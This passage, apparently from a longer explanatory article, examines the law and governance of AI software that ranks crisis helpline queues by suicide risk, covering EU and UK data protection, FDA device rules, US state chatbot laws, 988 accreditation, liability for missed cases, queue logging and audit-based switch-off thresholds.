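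Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If such a decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest ground, along with safeguards.

Ranking a helpline queue with AI may well count as an automated decision under EU data protection law. A counsellor eventually talks to the person, but nobody has judged whether that person should wait 10 minutes or 100. The EU's Court of Justice read the term broadly in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

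A live alert is more likely to fall outside Article 22, because a counsellor decides what to do. That could be true even if staff follow nearly every alert. *When is a decision automated*, an article about migration decisions, argues that legal definitions don't capture the many systems that assist officials without replacing them. *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Ljungholm, 2026) also finds structural gaps in Article 22 and the AI Act.

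Helplines that score messages would usually need a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people and of how the organisation will reduce them.

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general limits on automated decisions but kept tighter ones for health data, so a British helpline that ranks texters faces much the same question as one in the EU. British medical device rules could also apply if the supplier intends the software for a medical purpose.

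In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, mostly covers insurers and care providers that bill electronically. A helpline that never bills anyone may not be covered, but a 988 centre that bills Medicaid probably is.

### When a risk flag is a medical device in the United States

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to treat or prevent disease. Software advertised as detecting suicide risk comes closer to this definition than software advertised as managing a queue, even if the two work in the same way.

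Software that only reorders a list can still be a medical device. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates programs that move urgent scans up a radiologist's worklist. However, helpline software differs from these programs in that it analyses conversation rather than medical images.

Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must advise a health care professional, who must be able to check the basis for the advice instead of relying mainly on it. Most helplines would struggle to meet these conditions, because many counsellors have no professional licence and, in a ranked queue, nobody checks the advice before it takes effect. FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, but remained concerned about urgent decisions, where a professional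 may have no time to check the reasoning.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA asks developers to report how well their software works for different groups and to plan for monitoring it after release. Both are good practices for a helpline to adopt, but the guidance covers products that are already devices. An FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI in November 2025, focusing on software that treats patients. That discussion is therefore more relevant to an AI system that speaks to people before a counsellor does than to a hidden score that ranks them in the queue.

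The FDA does not appear to have ruled on crisis line triage. A supplier could ask the agency for its view before selling the software, and a helpline could make that a condition of buying it.

### State laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

American states have passed several laws on AI and mental health since 2025, but most concern software that talks to people:

| State law | Main rule | Does it cover queue ranking? |
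|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | Bans AI therapy and limits how licensed professionals use AI | Possibly, where a licensed professional uses the software |
| California, in force January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | No, because ranking software holds no conversation |
| New York, in force November 2025 | AI companions must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | No, for the same reason |

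The Illinois law comes closest to covering triage because it forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states" when they provide therapy. It defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. A clinician who supervises a crisis line could worry that a suicide risk score counts as detecting a mental state.

But the same law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. If crisis counselling counted as therapy, the law would also forbid much of the work that unlicensed counsellors do, which legislators probably did not intend. The law also exempts peer support. A centre in Illinois should still get legal advice, since each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

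Nevada and Utah passed laws on mental health AI in 2025, and legislators in Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot bills in 2026. These measures focus on what a chatbot tells people or claims to be. A helpline that let an AI system respond to people before a counsellor did would have to check whether the system met each state's definition, especially if it kept information about people between conversations.

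The chatbot laws may affect crisis line queues indirectly, because more people will contact the lines if more chatbots refer users to them. State lawmakers have not set any standard for how software should rank these people.

### Accreditation and reviews after a death

Because few laws clearly apply, a helpline's contracts and accreditation matter more. 988 Lifeline requires its centres to hold accreditation from an approved body, such as the American Association of Suicidology or the International Council of Helplines. An unaccredited centre can join provisionally if its area needs one, but must get accredited within a year. Centres that answer texts and chats also have six months to start seeking a separate accreditation for online support.

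Centres must investigate complaints and "sentinel events", which are serious events, such as a death, that they learn about after a contact. In both cases, 988 Lifeline tells them to examine transcripts, recordings and documentation. These records should show whether a counsellor asked about suicide, but a transcript doesn't show why someone waited 40 minutes to reach one, and there may be no transcript for someone who gave up in the queue.

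A centre may not hold the records needed to explain how contacts were ranked. 988 centres that answer texts and chats must use a shared platform, run either by Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers 988, or set up by their state. 988 bars centres from sorting contacts by risk themselves, so any approved ranking software would probably run on a shared platform. The centre could then review its counsellor's work, but only the platform's operator could explain why contacts were queued in a particular order.

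International bodies have not filled the gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, a page the International Association for Suicide Prevention updated in October 2026, describes a taskforce that develops guidance for governments, practitioners and technology companies. The page raises concerns about safety, accountability and fairness, particularly in poorer countries, but helpline triage is not among the activities it lists.

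Child Helpline International, a network of more than 150 helplines, published guidelines on AI in July 2026. They mainly concern children who use chatbots for support, but under them helplines should also be open about their own AI and answer honestly when a child asks whether they are talking to a person. The guidelines describe AI bots as unsuitable for crises, including when someone feels suicidal. A member helpline that followed this advice would not let a chatbot speak first to a suicidal child, but could still use AI to rank its queue. Helen Mason, the network's executive director, wrote that the guidelines don't explore how AI might support helplines' own operations, and that members are still discussing this.

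Under the guidelines, helplines should record harm that outside chatbots cause and name a person to handle such cases. A helpline could use the same procedure when its own software fails.

### Who could be liable for a missed case

Suppose a person at imminent risk texts a helpline, the triage system scores them as low risk, and they die before a counsellor replies. In a typical American negligence claim, the family would have to show that the defendant owed the person a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so contributed to the death. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold others responsible for a suicide, with exceptions where the defendant had a special responsibility for the person.

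The helpline is the most obvious defendant. It invited the person to make contact, and its automatic reply may have encouraged them to wait instead of seeking help elsewhere. One missed case wouldn't prove that the helpline was careless, because even good software misses people. The family would have a stronger claim if the helpline had never tested the software on messages it had received, or had ignored an audit showing that the software missed many people.

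Even then, the family would have to show what difference the low score made. In the earlier queue with one busy counsellor, an unflagged person waits about 100 minutes under the loose setting, compared with 90 in order of arrival and 10 for someone flagged. The helpline would argue that ranking added only 10 minutes to the person's wait, and the family would argue that the mistake added 90. Both figures are right, but the 10 minutes reflects the decision to rank at all, while the 90 reflects the quality of the software.

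The software supplier may have limited its liability to the helpline by contract, but that wouldn't necessarily stop the family from suing. American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The alleged design flaws in that chatbot are a different kind of failure from a ranking error.

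The EU is making it easier for families to bring claims against software suppliers. Its new product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A family would have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. If the supplier fails to disclose relevant court-ordered evidence, the court must presume that the software was defective.

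The network administrator could be liable if it chose the software, set the threshold or ran the platform. The Zoroya lawsuit names 988's administrator as well as local care providers, so families may sue everyone involved and let them dispute who controlled what. 988 Lifeline requires centres to carry liability insurance of at least $1 million per event and $3 million in total, covering both volunteers and staff. Centres should check whether their policies exclude harm caused by AI.

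A counsellor who never saw the person in the queue is the least plausible defendant. One who ignored a clear warning during a conversation is more exposed to a claim, but an employer is usually liable for its staff's ordinary mistakes. In the United States, a 1997 federal law protects nonprofit volunteers from most claims of ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence, and it doesn't protect the nonprofit itself.

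### How an unlogged ranking hides the cause

Without a log of the ranking, it may be impossible to tell which of these organisations was at fault. Suppose someone texts when 12 people are already waiting, and a counsellor comes free every two minutes. If texts were answered in order of arrival, this person would be 13th and wait 26 minutes. But the software gives them a low score and moves 12 people who texted later ahead of them, so they are answered 25th, after 50 minutes.

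If the helpline recorded only when the wait started and ended, a reviewer would see a 50-minute wait on a busy night and probably blame staffing. A log of the queue would show that staffing accounted for 26 minutes and the ranking for 24. It could also show other causes, such as a software outage or a score that arrived late.

To reconstruct why someone waited as long as they did, the helpline needs a record of each person's score, the threshold, the software version, every change in their place in the queue and the number of counsellors available. Running the software again after a death is unreliable, because an update may have changed how it scores the same message.

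The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to preserve evidence for lawsuits. The Zoroya lawsuit became public nearly two years after the contact it concerns, and the EU's new product liability rules generally give people three years to sue. Keeping records longer creates a privacy risk, but a helpline could reduce it by storing scores and queue positions separately from the messages and limiting who can link them.

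### What a deployment file should hold

A helpline should be able to explain its software without relying on the supplier's brochure or one employee's memory. It could keep a single file, started before launch and updated with every change:

| Part of the file | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the score may affect and what it may not, such as the decision to send police |
| Threshold | The setting, who approved it, and how many false alarms the line accepts for each extra person found |
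| Test results | Missed cases and false alarms on the line's own opening messages, by age, gender, language and message length |
| Audits | Random checks of unflagged conversations, including what counsellors found, and of people who left the queue |
| Incidents | Deaths, complaints, near misses and outages, with the queue log for each |
| Switch-off rule | What triggers it, who can act at any hour, and how the line will then order its queue |

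An organisation chart is weak evidence that anyone oversees the software, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. Better evidence includes the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, when they must step in and whom they alert.

Testing a triage system separately for each language or demographic group takes more data than many helplines expect. If 5% of the 200 people at imminent risk who contact the hypothetical helpline each month write in Spanish, that is only 10 people, and one more missed case would lower the measured sensitivity by 10 percentage points. A year's data would cover about 120 people, which is enough to distinguish 90% sensitivity from 75%, but not reliably from 85%.

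Helplines may hesitate to collect details such as ethnicity or sexual orientation to test a triage system for bias. The EU's July 2026 regulation allows organisations to use such data to find and correct bias when less sensitive data would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The switch-off rule should include a numerical threshold, because staff may otherwise keep explaining away bad results. Suppose the invented line uses the loose setting and audits 500 random unflagged conversations a month, which would normally turn up about one missed person. If the line suspended the software whenever reviewers found four or more, it would do so by mistake in about 3% of months when the software was working properly. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, each audit would have about an 80% chance of triggering a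 suspension.

A monthly audit is too slow to catch a sudden fault. The invented helpline would normally get about 39 flags a day, so half a day without any should prompt an immediate check. The supervisor on duty should be able to return the queue to order of arrival without waiting for a manager or the supplier, and should practise doing so on a quiet shift.
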